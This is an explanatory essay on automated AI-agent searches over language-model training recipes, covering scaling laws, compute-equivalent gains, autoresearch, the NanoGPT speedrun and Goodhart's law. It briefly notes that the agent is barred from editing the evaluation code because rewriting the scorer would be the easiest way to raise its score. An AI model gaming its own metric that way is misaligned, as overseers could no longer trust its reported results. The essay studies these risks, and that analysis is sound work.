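# Does automated search for training recipes select exceptions to the known regularities of deep learning?

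## What does it mean for a training recipe to beat the compute frontier?

In automated recipe search, an AI system edits a recipe for training other AI models, trains a model with it, and keeps the changes that improve a score. If the score rewards models that learn more from a given amount of computation than past experience predicts, the search may collect recipes for which other known regularities of deep learning also fail. People may then understand the resulting models less well.

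The models at issue are mostly language models, which are neural networks that predict text. A language model has many adjustable values, called parameters. During training it receives text as tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. After each batch, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct next token more probable. The usual measure of success is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in text it was not trained on. A lower loss is better.

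Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Training a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 29 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^17 operations. The training recipe is everything that determines how a model is trained: the architecture, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes), the schedule that sets how large those changes are over time, the other hyperparameters (settings that a person picks in advance), the data and the code. The standard recipe today is a Transformer trained with either an Adam-family optimizer or a newer one, Muon.

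### The frontier and its law

One recipe and one compute budget still leave a choice between a large model that reads little text and a small model that reads a lot. Some split gives the lowest loss. Mark that lowest loss for each budget, draw a curve through the marks, and the result is the recipe's compute frontier. It usually has this form:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

C is training compute, and L(C) is the lowest loss the recipe reaches with it. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because text is not fully predictable. L − E is the reducible loss. A sets its scale, and α, the scaling exponent, sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − α·log C, so plotting log(L − E) against log C gives a straight line with slope −α.

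The form follows from a more basic one, which *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents as the classical starting point. Loss is the sum of a floor, a term that falls as a power of the number of parameters, and a term that falls as a power of the amount of data. Compute is proportional to parameters times data. When compute is split optimally between the two, the falling terms stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows, so both terms and their sum fall as the same power of compute. If the exponents for parameters and data are ι and κ, the exponent for compute is ικ/(ι + κ).

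Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude, and concluded that a growing budget should go mostly into bigger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. According to Lourie and colleagues, developers who followed the 2020 advice under-trained their early language models. Developers could beat the first famous frontier with the same architecture and the same compute by dividing the compute differently between model size and data, so it was not really a frontier.

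In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, a fair example of current practice, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 Transformers, 85 on each of three datasets, at budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. They varied model size and token count at each budget and fitted their curves through the best points. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) describes fitting a curve to the loss-compute frontier as common practice, and leaves out the floor for simplicity. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that with a finite dataset, the lowest attainable loss levels off above E, and that past a certain model size it rises however much compute is used.

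Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give the most convenient fit for calculations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small modern Transformers, with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, on web text. Fitting the frontier points from 10^16 operations upward, they got α = 0.093, A = 86.2 and E = 1.9. With those values, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute.

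A recipe beats the frontier when its loss at some compute budget lies below the curve for the recipe it competes with. The distance from the curve is the residual. A favourable residual may come from poor hyperparameters in the reference rather than from a new invention. Lourie and colleagues fitted frontiers to models of 4 to 34 million parameters after trying different numbers of hyperparameter settings per size. No law was visible with 4 settings, the law was clear but imprecise with 64, and it was accurate only with 256. A well-tuned copy of the same recipe would therefore look like a discovery if the reference had been tuned with only a handful of tries.

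The curve may also have the wrong shape. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, compared optimizers on Transformers of up to 2.6 billion parameters and found that a single power law overestimated the loss at the large end of their range. They preferred a formula with two power-law terms, one for the steep early fall in loss and one for the slower later fall. At a large enough scale, an ordinary recipe would beat the single power law without any change to the recipe.

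### From loss to compute

Researchers convert differences in loss into compute because a difference of, say, 0.02 doesn't tell most people much. Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain of a new recipe over an old one as a function f(C) such that the new recipe with compute C/f(C) reaches the same loss as the old recipe with compute C. A gain of 2 means the new recipe needs half the compute to reach the same loss. Earlier work mostly treated the gain as a single number, but a function allows it to vary with the amount of compute.

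Suppose a new recipe lowers the reducible loss by 1% at every budget, with E and α unchanged. Its A is then 0.99 times the old one. Setting the two reducible losses equal gives

f = (1/0.99)^(1/α) = (1/0.99)^(10.75) ≈ 1.11

The old recipe needs about 11% more compute to match the new one's loss, so the new one needs about 10% less. The exponent 1/α makes this difference in compute much larger than the 1% difference in loss, because loss falls slowly with compute. The flatter the curve, the more compute the same improvement saves. With Hoffmann's α, about 0.154, a 1% improvement in loss would save only about 6%.

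The compute saved by a 1% fall in loss also depends on whether the 1% is of the total loss or only the reducible part. At 10^17 operations, the fitted curve gives a total loss of about 4.16, of which 2.26 is reducible. A 1% fall in the total is a 1.8% fall in the reducible part, and saves about 18% of the compute, compared with 10% for a 1% fall in reducible loss. If the fit held as far as 10^22 operations, where the irreducible floor makes up much more of the loss, a 1% fall in total loss would save over 30%. This makes reported gains in loss hard to compare when the floor isn't stated.

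### Shifting the curve and bending it

On logarithmic axes, the recipe in that example shifts the line down slightly without changing its slope, so the compute-equivalent gain is scale-invariant, meaning it is the same factor at every budget. A larger α makes the line steeper, so the gain changes with compute and is scale-dependent.

Take a recipe that raises α from 0.093 to 0.100 and matches the old recipe exactly at some reference budget C₀. The same algebra gives

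f(C) = (C/C₀)^(1 − 0.093/0.100) = (C/C₀)^0.07

At the reference budget f is 1, so the recipe gains nothing. At a million times that budget f is 10^0.42, or about 2.6, measured at the old recipe's compute as the definition requires. (Measured at the new recipe's compute, it would be about 2.8.) At a thousandth of the reference budget, the steeper recipe needs about 1.6 times as much compute as the old one, so it would fail a test at that scale.

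A alone does not determine which recipe is better. It is the height of the line at C = 1, a single arithmetic operation, which is far below the compute of any real training run. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an older kind of network, the LSTM, and got A = 39.7, less than half the Transformer's 86.2. The LSTM was still the worse recipe throughout the range they measured, because its exponent was only 0.067. If two recipes have the same α, the one with the smaller A is better. Otherwise, one has to compare the lines over the range of compute with data.

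Held and colleagues compare two recipes by dividing one's error by the other's, leaving out the floor that more compute can't remove, and fitting the ratio as γ·C^Δβ, where C is compute. The constant γ is the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference in how fast the recipes improve, so Δβ = 0 for a pure shift, where the ratio is the same at every scale. When they compared optimizers this way, Muon had the largest advantage over AdamW (the usual Adam variant) at small scale, and the advantage shrank as compute grew. A recipe can therefore beat the frontier at small scale even if it improves more slowly with compute.

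Real bends may be uncommon. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, undoing four post-2017 improvements to the Transformer moved the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, and they treat those improvements as nearly scale-invariant. Their main exception is the move from LSTMs to Transformers. Ferbach and colleagues report something similar for optimizers. By their measure, their best new optimizer saved up to 40% of compute against AdamW, and they say that the benefit persists and even improves with scale. But in their two-term fit, the exponent for the large-scale regime was 0.029 to 0.030 for every optimizer. In the appendix they describe the gap as a consistent vertical shift, which is slightly at odds with a benefit that improves with scale. The appendix is the more careful account, and they caution there that the differences are modest and need more scaling experiments.

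Bends are also much harder to establish than shifts. Across a twentyfold range of compute, a change in α of 0.007 alters the reducible loss by about 2%, and changes of convention can easily have a larger effect. When Ferbach and colleagues refitted the same AdamW runs under different assumptions about the floor, the exponent moved from 0.048 to 0.074. Counting operations in three different ways moved it between 0.065 and 0.074. They attribute much of the gap between Kaplan's exponent (0.050) and Hoffmann's (about 0.15) to a similar difference in convention, since Kaplan's describes total loss and Hoffmann's describes reducible loss. Even the closest earlier match to the Gundlach fit, a 2024 study by Porian, Wortsman and colleagues with the same tokenizer and slightly different data, gave exponents from 0.092 to 0.106, a range that contains the whole bend in the example. Showing that models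 designed by AI agents follow a steeper curve therefore requires using the same floor, compute formula and data for both recipes, and measuring the difference over a wide range of budgets.

### What people mean by "the trend"

Arguments about automated search often depend on whether a recipe follows "the trend" or departs from it. People use the term for the frontier of one fixed recipe, for the historical rate at which recipes improve, and for the other regularities that researchers have measured on standard recipes. They can switch meanings partway through an argument without anybody noticing.

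The frontier of a fixed recipe is a curve of loss against compute. Any genuine improvement in efficiency beats that curve by definition, because it means a lower loss for the same compute. The improved recipe doesn't remain an exception for long, because once people adopt it, they fit its own frontier and measure the next candidate against that.

The historical rate is how fast efficiency has improved over calendar time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or grew 2.83× a year. If that estimate is right, the 1% shift in the first example, a gain of 1.11×, equals between five and six weeks of ordinary progress. The 2.6× gain in the second, at the scale where it appears, equals about eleven months. A recipe that arrives one year after its reference and cuts compute by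 a factor of 2.8 is therefore far beyond the reference's frontier but only matches the historical rate.

The historical rate of progress depends on the recipe used as the baseline, so calling a result "in line with past progress" means little unless the baseline is stated. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers that all use mixture of experts, a technique that activates only part of the network for each token, and train with ever more compute. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of Transformers without the technique, so growth relative to those Transformers is zero.

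The other regularities share neither axis with the compute frontier. The three that matter most here are whether training stays stable, whether hyperparameters carry over from small models to large ones, and whether loss predicts scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability). We can't determine any of these from a low loss at one compute budget.

Recipes whose frontiers have almost the same slope can differ in stability. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with an older optimizer, stochastic gradient descent with momentum (each step carries over part of the steps before it), and found an exponent close to AdamW's and an efficiency gap of about 1.67×. But these runs were notably less stable, and scaling them with batches larger than 128 proved nearly impossible. The less stable recipe was also the less efficient one, so this result is no evidence that greater efficiency reduces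 stability. The standard AdamW recipe can also be unstable. Held and colleagues saw reproducible loss spikes at learning rates of 0.01 and above, and added two modifications to AdamW to smooth training, which they take as a sign that stability is not inherent in the base configuration.

Hyperparameter transfer lets developers tune hyperparameters on a small model and use the results to train a large one. Held and colleagues, for example, set the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size and in inverse proportion to the width of the network. Lourie and colleagues found that larger models are less sensitive to their hyperparameters, which helps such rules work. The share of random configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

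To predict benchmark accuracy, Held and colleagues first predict loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, with an S-shaped curve. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, the curve they fitted to their own models also held for outside families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3. But the result depended on how they posed the questions. Scale explained 28% of the variance in the models' loss on the exam when they scored only the answer letter, and 61% when they scored the letter together with the full text of the answer. Lourie and colleagues rely on a stronger finding from earlier work, that models trained on the same data with equal loss have equal capabilities, even if they differ in size, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer. This correspondence breaks when the training data change. A search that is allowed to edit the data can therefore break it, which a search confined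 to architecture and optimizer seems unable to do.

So a recipe can beat the old frontier and fit the historical rate of improvement without changing stability, transfer or the link to benchmarks. The search can reward departures from the frontier while its gains stay in line with the historical rate. Inferring a broken regularity from a good residual requires a further premise, that whatever moved the recipe off the frontier also disturbed something else.

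A change to the training recipe sometimes alters one regularity and leaves another intact. Lourie and colleagues compared Transformers that normalize their internal signals before each sublayer with Transformers that normalize them afterwards, as the original design did. Loss predicted accuracy on simple tests equally well for both, and all the models fell on the same curve. But the models that normalized first became much easier to tune as they grew, while the others became only slightly easier, and some of their runs still formed a second cluster stuck at a worse loss.

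## How does an automated recipe search work, and what is it rewarded for?

Whether a search disturbs other regularities depends partly on what it is allowed to change and how it scores each change. A small public example is autoresearch, a program that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. It has an AI coding agent work overnight on a script that trains a small language model on a single GPU.

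### One turn of the loop

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) divides the system into three files. The agent can edit only `train.py`, which contains the model, the optimizer (Muon and AdamW together) and the training loop. It can change anything in that file, including the architecture and the batch size. The agent must not edit `prepare.py`, which contains the data preparation and the evaluation. Otherwise the easiest way to improve the score would be to change how the program computes it. A person writes and revises the third file, `program.md`, which contains instructions in ordinary English.

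The agent starts by running the unmodified script to get a baseline. It then makes an edit, saves it, and trains a new model from scratch for exactly five minutes of clock time, not counting start-up. The locked code scores the model on validation text, which is kept out of training. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the edit and starts the next trial from there. If the score is no better, or the run crashes, the agent restores the previous version. It logs the result and tries something else. It gets through about 12 trials an hour, or 100 in a night.

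The score is validation bits per byte:

bits per byte = (sum of the losses on all tokens) / (ln 2 × total bytes in those tokens)

This is the loss from the previous section in different units. Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms to bits. Dividing by the number of bytes makes models with different vocabularies comparable, because a model with a larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, so its loss per token is higher. The locked file also fixes the passage length and the amount of validation text, about 21 million tokens.

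anwarshamim01, in *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, writes the selection rule formally. If c is the current script, c′ the edited script and J the score, the agent moves to c′ when J(c′) < J(c) and otherwise stays at c. This is a greedy search with one current best script and no required margin of improvement. A lucky run can therefore get a useless edit accepted.

In one overnight session on an H100, a data-centre GPU, the agent ran 126 trials in about ten and a half hours. It kept 23 changes and discarded 102, and one trial crashed. The score fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697. anwarshamim01 lists among the largest gains halving the batch size, using nine layers at about the same width, and raising the learning rate of the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model). These are familiar settings that a human researcher would also try.

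### The two-day run

Karpathy's best-known result comes from a different, longer run. He left an agent to tune a 12-layer model for two days, and according to VentureBeat it tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 that helped. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which records speed results for Karpathy's small language-model codebase, attributes this run to a private version of autoresearch. Running 700 five-minute trials on one GPU would take 58 hours, so the private version probably used shorter trials or more than one GPU.

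Karpathy then applied the changes to a model with 24 layers and measured the "time to GPT-2". This is how long eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on the CORE score. CORE combines results from 22 benchmarks. The time fell by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

The AI Corner lists several kept changes, most of which correct or retune parts that were already in the script. Attention, the part of a Transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones, had been too diffuse because a multiplier was missing, so the agent added it. The agent also regularized the value embeddings, extra token vectors that feed into attention, which Karpathy had left unregularized. It widened the bands that limit how far back attention reaches in some layers, and it adjusted AdamW's averaging constants, the weight-decay schedule and the initialization.

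The leaderboard notes also show how Karpathy turned a better recipe into a faster one. He kept the old run's launch command but cut the training tokens per parameter from 9.5 to 8.7, shortening training until the new recipe's loss was just below the old one's (0.71808 against 0.71854). That cut reduced training time by about 8% if the parameter count didn't change, and the other 3% or so presumably came from faster steps.

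If 20 changes multiply to 1.12×, the average change is worth

1.12^(1/20) ≈ 1.006

or about 0.6%. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a 0.6% saving in compute corresponds to a fall of about 0.05% in reducible loss. Karpathy timed the changes together on the larger model, so some of them may have contributed much more than the average and others nothing. For a sense of what such a step is worth, METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates that each further 1% improvement in a similar contest costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that price the average kept change would be worth about $1,400, though nanochat was a much younger project and its improvements may have been cheaper to find.

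### How small steps add up

None of these edits looks like an exception to a known regularity. But the agent compares each edit only with the current best script, and the rule doesn't limit how far that script can drift from the original. If the agent could repeat this round's results ten more times, it would make 200 more changes, and the gains would compound to about 3.2×. The final recipe could then differ from the original in its optimizer, attention and initialization.

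Each step also depends on the earlier ones. The agent accepts the twentieth change because it helps a script that already contains the other 19, but that change may do nothing for the original script. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes this problem in a later search, in which two coding agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. When the company had one agent go back over its best recipe and remove parts, the recipe improved.

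Greedy search can also miss improvements. If two edits help only in combination and the agent tries them one at a time, it will discard both. An agent that can rewrite the whole file may make both edits at once, but the rule doesn't reward it for a failed edit that looks promising. So a greedy chain can end far from its starting script, or it can stall nearby after fixing the obvious mistakes. Twenty adjustments to a script that already used Muon and AdamW don't seem to have moved it far.

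### The NanoGPT speedrun

The other common test bed, the NanoGPT speedrun, began as a contest among people. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed validation loss as fast as they can on eight H100s. The main track starts from GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and sets a target loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The organisers chose 3.28 to match Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 small, according to ecosyste.ms' *modded-nanogpt*. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that this reproduction took the equivalent of 45 minutes on the same hardware. METR (2026) also describes a medium track, which starts from a 350-million-parameter model and has a target of 2.92.

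As of early 2025, the rules in *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's repository, forbade changes to the training and validation data but allowed changes to the batch size, sequence length and attention structure. Because the final loss varies from run to run, contestants also had to submit enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that their recipe's mean loss was at or below 3.28. If the true mean were above that target, results this good would occur less than 1% of the time. Autoresearch has no such test and accepts an edit after one run.

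A newer track counts optimizer steps instead of time. According to Prime Intellect, the model, data and architecture are fixed, and contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings such as the learning rate, schedule, weight decay and initialization. Whoever reaches the target loss in the fewest steps wins, however long each step takes. Results must also clear a statistical noise floor, so that nobody can win by picking a lucky random seed.

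A May 2026 record on the time track shows how contestants turn an improvement in loss into a faster run. djdumpling (2026) and two classmates at Yale added a learned gate to each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. This change let them train for 30 fewer steps and still reach a loss of 3.28. The record fell by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds.

The contest is convenient for testing agents because every record comes with its code. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* turns it into 19 tasks, in each of which an agent starts with the previous record's script and must reproduce the next improvement. The record history also shows that modest improvements made by people can add up to a large one. By METR's count, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, an average reduction of about 4% per record.

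Automated search for parts of a recipe is older than either test bed. In neural architecture search, which became popular after 2016, a program proposed network designs, trained them, and used their accuracy to decide what to propose next. In 2021 an automated search at Google over Transformer variants found squared ReLU, a simple function applied inside each layer, which speedrun contestants later adopted. In 2023 Google researchers found the optimizer Lion by mutating and selecting short programs. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose edits to programs and keeps a population of programs that score well. METR notes that AlphaEvolve has sped up GPU kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic. The earliest of these searches chose from lists of components that people had written, whereas an agent in autoresearch can write anything that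 fits in the file.

### Why a good score is a residual

Neither autoresearch nor the speedrun mentions a compute frontier. Their scores reward departures from one all the same.

Let L₀(C) be the starting recipe's frontier, and suppose a candidate reaches loss L with compute C. Its residual, measured as a difference in loss, is

r = L₀(C) − L

If every candidate gets the same compute, L₀(C) is the same for all of them. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking, so the candidate with the lowest loss has the largest residual.

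Now fix the target loss instead, and let C₀ be the compute that the starting recipe needs to reach it. A candidate that reaches the target with compute C has a compute-equivalent gain of f = C₀/C. Since C₀ is the same for everyone, using the least compute means having the largest gain. The frontier slopes downward, so a point below it is also to the left of it, and any candidate with a positive r has an f above 1. For the power law in the previous section, the two are linked by

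f = ((L₀(C) − E) / (L − E))^(1/α)

A chain of accepted edits also maximises this quantity step by step. If the gains are all measured at the same target loss, they multiply to give the total gain over the starting recipe, so each improvement over the current best script widens the distance from the original frontier. An agent told only to "make training more efficient" is selecting for large residuals, whether or not anyone has fitted a curve. According to VentureBeat, when a user asked whether the overnight improvement from 0.9979 to 0.9697 was noticeable, Karpathy replied, "All we're doing is optimizing performance per compute".

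That improvement was larger than it looks. Five minutes on an H100 is very roughly 10^17 operations, and at that budget, a 2.8% fall in total loss corresponds to a gain of about 1.8× under the fit by Gundlach and colleagues. They used different text and a different tokenizer, so this is only a rough estimate. Halving the batch size improved the script, which means it was poorly tuned to begin with, so much of the gain probably only brought it closer to its own frontier. The search is rewarded equally for catching up with the frontier and for going beyond it.

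When two recipes' curves cross, the two kinds of contest can also have different winners, with one recipe winning at a fixed compute and the other at a fixed loss.

Neither contest measures compute exactly. Autoresearch and the main speedrun track measure time, which depends on how efficiently the code uses the hardware. METR describes one speedrun record, credited jointly to a person and an AI system called Aster, that improved a kernel's memory access. Such a change saves time but leaves the calculation essentially the same, so it gives little reason to expect an unfamiliar model. The step-counting track ignores how much arithmetic each step takes, so an optimizer that does far more per step isn't penalized. A score therefore rewards the residual exactly only when it measures the same resource as the frontier.

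### What the score doesn't measure

A five-minute trial measures a recipe at one scale on one machine. Karpathy warns that results from different computing platforms aren't comparable, because the search finds whatever works best on the hardware it runs on. The best settings also change with model size. nanochat used a batch of about 0.5 million tokens, tuned on the 12-layer model, until Karpathy found that a 26-layer model did better with 1 million. A search confined to the 12-layer model could not have found this. nanochat's maintainers try to guard against the problem by accepting only changes that generalise to other depths, but they apply this condition themselves after the search.

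The search checks stability only crudely. It rejects a recipe if the run crashes, but a recipe that fails one time in twenty will usually pass a single trial. The speedrun's repeated runs test whether the average loss is low enough, so they give little evidence of how close the recipe is to failing at a higher learning rate or in a longer run.

The agent in autoresearch also gets no reward for benchmark results, but the recipe from its two-day run scored higher on the CORE benchmark than the old recipe did at almost the same validation loss, which Karpathy had matched. He trained the old recipe seven times, with a mean CORE score of 0.2571, and the new one five times, with a mean of 0.2690. The difference is more than twice the standard deviation of the seven older runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the new runs varied about as much. Both recipes used the same dataset, so by the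 rule that Lourie and colleagues rely on, equal loss should have meant equal capability. The new recipe seems to be a slight exception, but the evidence is weak because the leaderboard gives only one loss figure for the older recipe and CORE is a noisy measure.

Developers usually train a language model further after this first stage, to make it follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Autoresearch and the speedrun both stop before that. Two recipes with the same score could produce models that respond differently to the later training, and the search would have no basis for choosing between them.

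The score also doesn't include how well people can understand the trained network or explain why the recipe works. As informal substitutes, Karpathy tells the agent in its default instructions that a tiny gain isn't worth ugly complexity, and nanochat's maintainers weigh a speed-up against code that is "gnarly" or "too esoteric". Both preferences favour readable code, but a one-line change to the initialization would easily satisfy them even if it altered what the network learns in ways nobody could explain.

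## Why might such a search select recipes that break other regularities?

Leaving a property out of the score doesn't by itself damage the property. Chess tournaments don't score height, and the winners are presumably about as tall as everyone else. A search that ignores stability or hyperparameter transfer will harm them only if good scores and harm tend to go together. The argument that they do has four premises:

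1. Researchers measured the known regularities of deep learning on standard recipes.
2. Automated recipe search rewards distance beyond the compute frontier.
3. The recipes farthest beyond the frontier have unusual configurations.
4. In unusual configurations, the other regularities are less likely to hold.

If all four are true, a successful search will tend to select recipes that break other regularities, and people who rely on those regularities will understand the resulting models less well.

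No paper appears to set out the whole argument, though a forum post may well do so. Different people have made parts of it, usually for other purposes. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs on the Line* that laws relating compute to loss depend on the data, architecture and optimizer settings, which makes them hard to transfer between setups. The premise about rewards follows from how the scores work.

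*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes automated research by language models as having an "unbounded action space" and presents this as an advantage over neural architecture search. The paper shows that an agent can reach unusual recipes, but not that the best recipes are unusual.

The claim that relations fail in extreme cases comes from Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). A researcher at a frontier laboratory, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), raised the worry in the conclusion, naming as a major milestone the point at which people can't understand how a model works at all. The researcher's remark doesn't include the argument given here for how that could happen.

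### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

The idea that a regularity can fail when people rely on it predates deep learning. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes the British monetary authorities' troubled experience with a new approach they adopted in 1971. In that paper, first published in 1975, he wrote that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns genuine regularities rather than flukes, and that these regularities depend heavily on the institutions in place when people collected the data. In deep learning, the standard recipe is the counterpart of those institutions.

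Read strictly, Goodhart's law supports only part of the argument. The search optimizes loss, and people treat low loss as a sign of a capable model, so the law applies to the link between loss and ability. Nobody uses hyperparameter transfer to guide the search, so the law alone gives no reason to expect transfer to fail.

Manheim and Garrabrant split the law into several mechanisms. They suppose that someone has a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and so accepts the cases in which M exceeds some threshold. In the regressional form, the metric is the goal plus random noise:

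M = G + normal(μ, σ²)

Cases with a high metric M then tend to have both a high goal G and lucky noise, so G is predictably lower than M suggests. If the goal and the noise have equal variance and both average zero, the expected true gain is half the measured one. In recipe search this is the winner's curse, and it exaggerates the gain without changing anything else about the recipe. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that this shouldn't count as Goodhart's law, because the metric is as good a guide among the high scorers as it was before. That seems right for the present purpose, since a lucky seed gives no reason to expect trouble with hyperparameter transfer.

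The argument depends on the other form, extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes cases into a region where old relations no longer hold. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen.

One reason is model insufficiency. People fit a simple relation to ordinary cases and ignore a small error, which grows outside the range of those cases. Suppose the true relation is y = x + 0.01x³, and every observation has x between −1 and 1. The cubic term never exceeds 0.01 there, so a straight line fits almost perfectly. At x = 5 the cubic term adds 1.25, a quarter of what the line predicts. Similarly, a single power law can fit small training runs but overestimate the loss of large ones.

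The other is a change of regime, where the relation itself differs beyond some boundary a:

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a

One example is the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. Even careful measurements at low altitude can't reveal this change. Learning rates seem to have a similar boundary. Raising the rate can speed up training until the loss begins to spike, and the spikes may be hard to predict from measurements taken at much lower rates.

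In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related criticism of the statistical models that economists used to compare policies. The models summarised how people had behaved under past policies. But people take policy into account when they decide what to do, so a new policy changes the relations that the models treat as fixed. The usual example is the Phillips curve, a historical relation in which low unemployment went with high inflation. If a government accepted higher inflation to lower unemployment, people would come to expect the inflation and change their behaviour, and the relation would shift.

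This mechanism doesn't carry over directly, because neural networks don't form expectations about the search that selects their recipes. A better analogy is with how people choose recipes. Standard recipes became standard partly because developers kept what scaled predictably, and nanochat's maintainers still do this by accepting only changes that work at several depths. Some regularities may therefore hold partly because people selected recipes that follow them, rather than because of a general property of neural networks. If so, letting an agent select on loss alone would be a change of policy in Lucas's sense, and it could weaken the regularities even if none of the agent's recipes looked strange.

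### A model of residuals and deviations

A simple statistical model shows how much the premises need. Let R be a recipe's residual, with positive values for recipes that beat the frontier. Let D be its deviation from some other regularity. For a transfer rule, D might be the amount by which the rule misjudges the best learning rate for a large model, counted as positive when the rule sets the rate too high. Measure both in standard deviations among ordinary recipes, so that each has mean 0 and spread 1. If they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then

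E[D | R] = ρR

and the spread of D around that average is √(1 − ρ²), whatever the value of R.

Suppose a search tries N independent recipes and keeps the one with the largest R. The expected maximum of N normal draws grows slowly with N. The last column of the table shows a different case, in which ρ is zero but the spread of D rises with R as 1 + 0.3R, where 0.3 is only an illustrative value.

| Recipes tried | Expected best R | Average D if ρ = 0.1 | Average D if ρ = 0.5 | Spread of D if ρ = 0 and the spread grows |
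|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

A recipe counts as breaking the regularity if D is above 2 or below −2. About 4.6% of ordinary recipes do. With ρ = 0.1, the winner of a thousand trials has about a 5.6% chance of breaking it, a negligible increase. With ρ = 0.5, the chance is about 33%.

If ρ is zero and the spread is constant, the winner is no more likely than any other recipe to break the regularity, however extreme its score. But if the spread grows as in the last column, the winner of a thousand trials has about a 31% chance of breaking it, nearly the same as with ρ = 0.5. The average D is still zero, so a researcher who checked only for a correlation between residuals and deviations would miss the problem.

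People could also correct for the deviation more easily with a stable correlation, because it goes in a known direction by a roughly predictable amount. For example, a developer who knew that efficient recipes need lower learning rates than the rule gives could adjust the rule. The relationship between R and D doesn't break down in this case, since the same line links them throughout. A growing spread is closer to extremal Goodhart, because the regularity becomes a worse guide and people can't tell in which direction it will fail.

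Going from 1,000 recipes to 100,000 raises the expected best R by only about a third, while going from ρ = 0.1 to ρ = 0.5 multiplies the average deviation by five. R can also be strongly correlated with deviations from only a few regularities if those deviations are uncorrelated with one another. The squares of their correlations with R can't add up to more than 1, so at most four of them can have a correlation of 0.5 with R. This limit doesn't apply to a growing spread, which could affect any number of regularities.

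The model's least realistic assumption is that the trials are independent draws. An agent like the one in autoresearch makes a chain of edits, and small side effects can accumulate. A correlation between an edit's benefit and its side effect that is too weak to matter in a single selection can therefore outweigh random variation over a long chain. Karpathy's two-day run kept about 20 edits out of 700. If the edits' effects on the score were normally distributed and these were the best 20, the average kept edit was about 2.3 standard deviations better than the average edit. With a correlation of ρ = 0.1, each kept edit would shift D by 0.23 on average, for a total of about 4.6, while the random part of the side effects would have a spread of about 4.5. After 200 such edits, the systematic shift would be about 46 and the random spread about 14.

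But these totals are measured in side effects of single edits, which may be tiny. If an ordinary edit moves a regularity by a hundredth of its standard deviation, a total of 4.6 is negligible and 46 is about half a standard deviation. Karpathy's edits also probably weren't normally distributed, and an agent that runs out of easy fixes may start making different kinds of edits.

### What the argument has to show

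A record recipe departs from the old compute frontier by definition. That departure is harmless and shouldn't be counted as an example of the predicted damage. In the model, a high R alone implies nothing about D. The claim that search selects recipes that break other regularities depends on either a correlation or a growing spread, which only measurements can establish.

The best evidence for a small effect concerns the link between loss on one kind of text and loss on another. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. For each setup they plotted loss on ordinary text against loss on the correct answers to test questions, and fitted

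L_test ≈ K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where K and κ set the shape of the curve and the two E's are the lowest losses that the setup can reach. Then they changed one ingredient, trained again, and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer had a minor effect, and changing model size, context length or optimizer settings had little or none. Even replacing a Llama-style Transformer with Mamba, which processes text by a different mechanism, moved the curve only slightly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers can freely optimize architecture for training efficiency without harming performance on other tasks, which almost directly contradicts the argument for this regularity.

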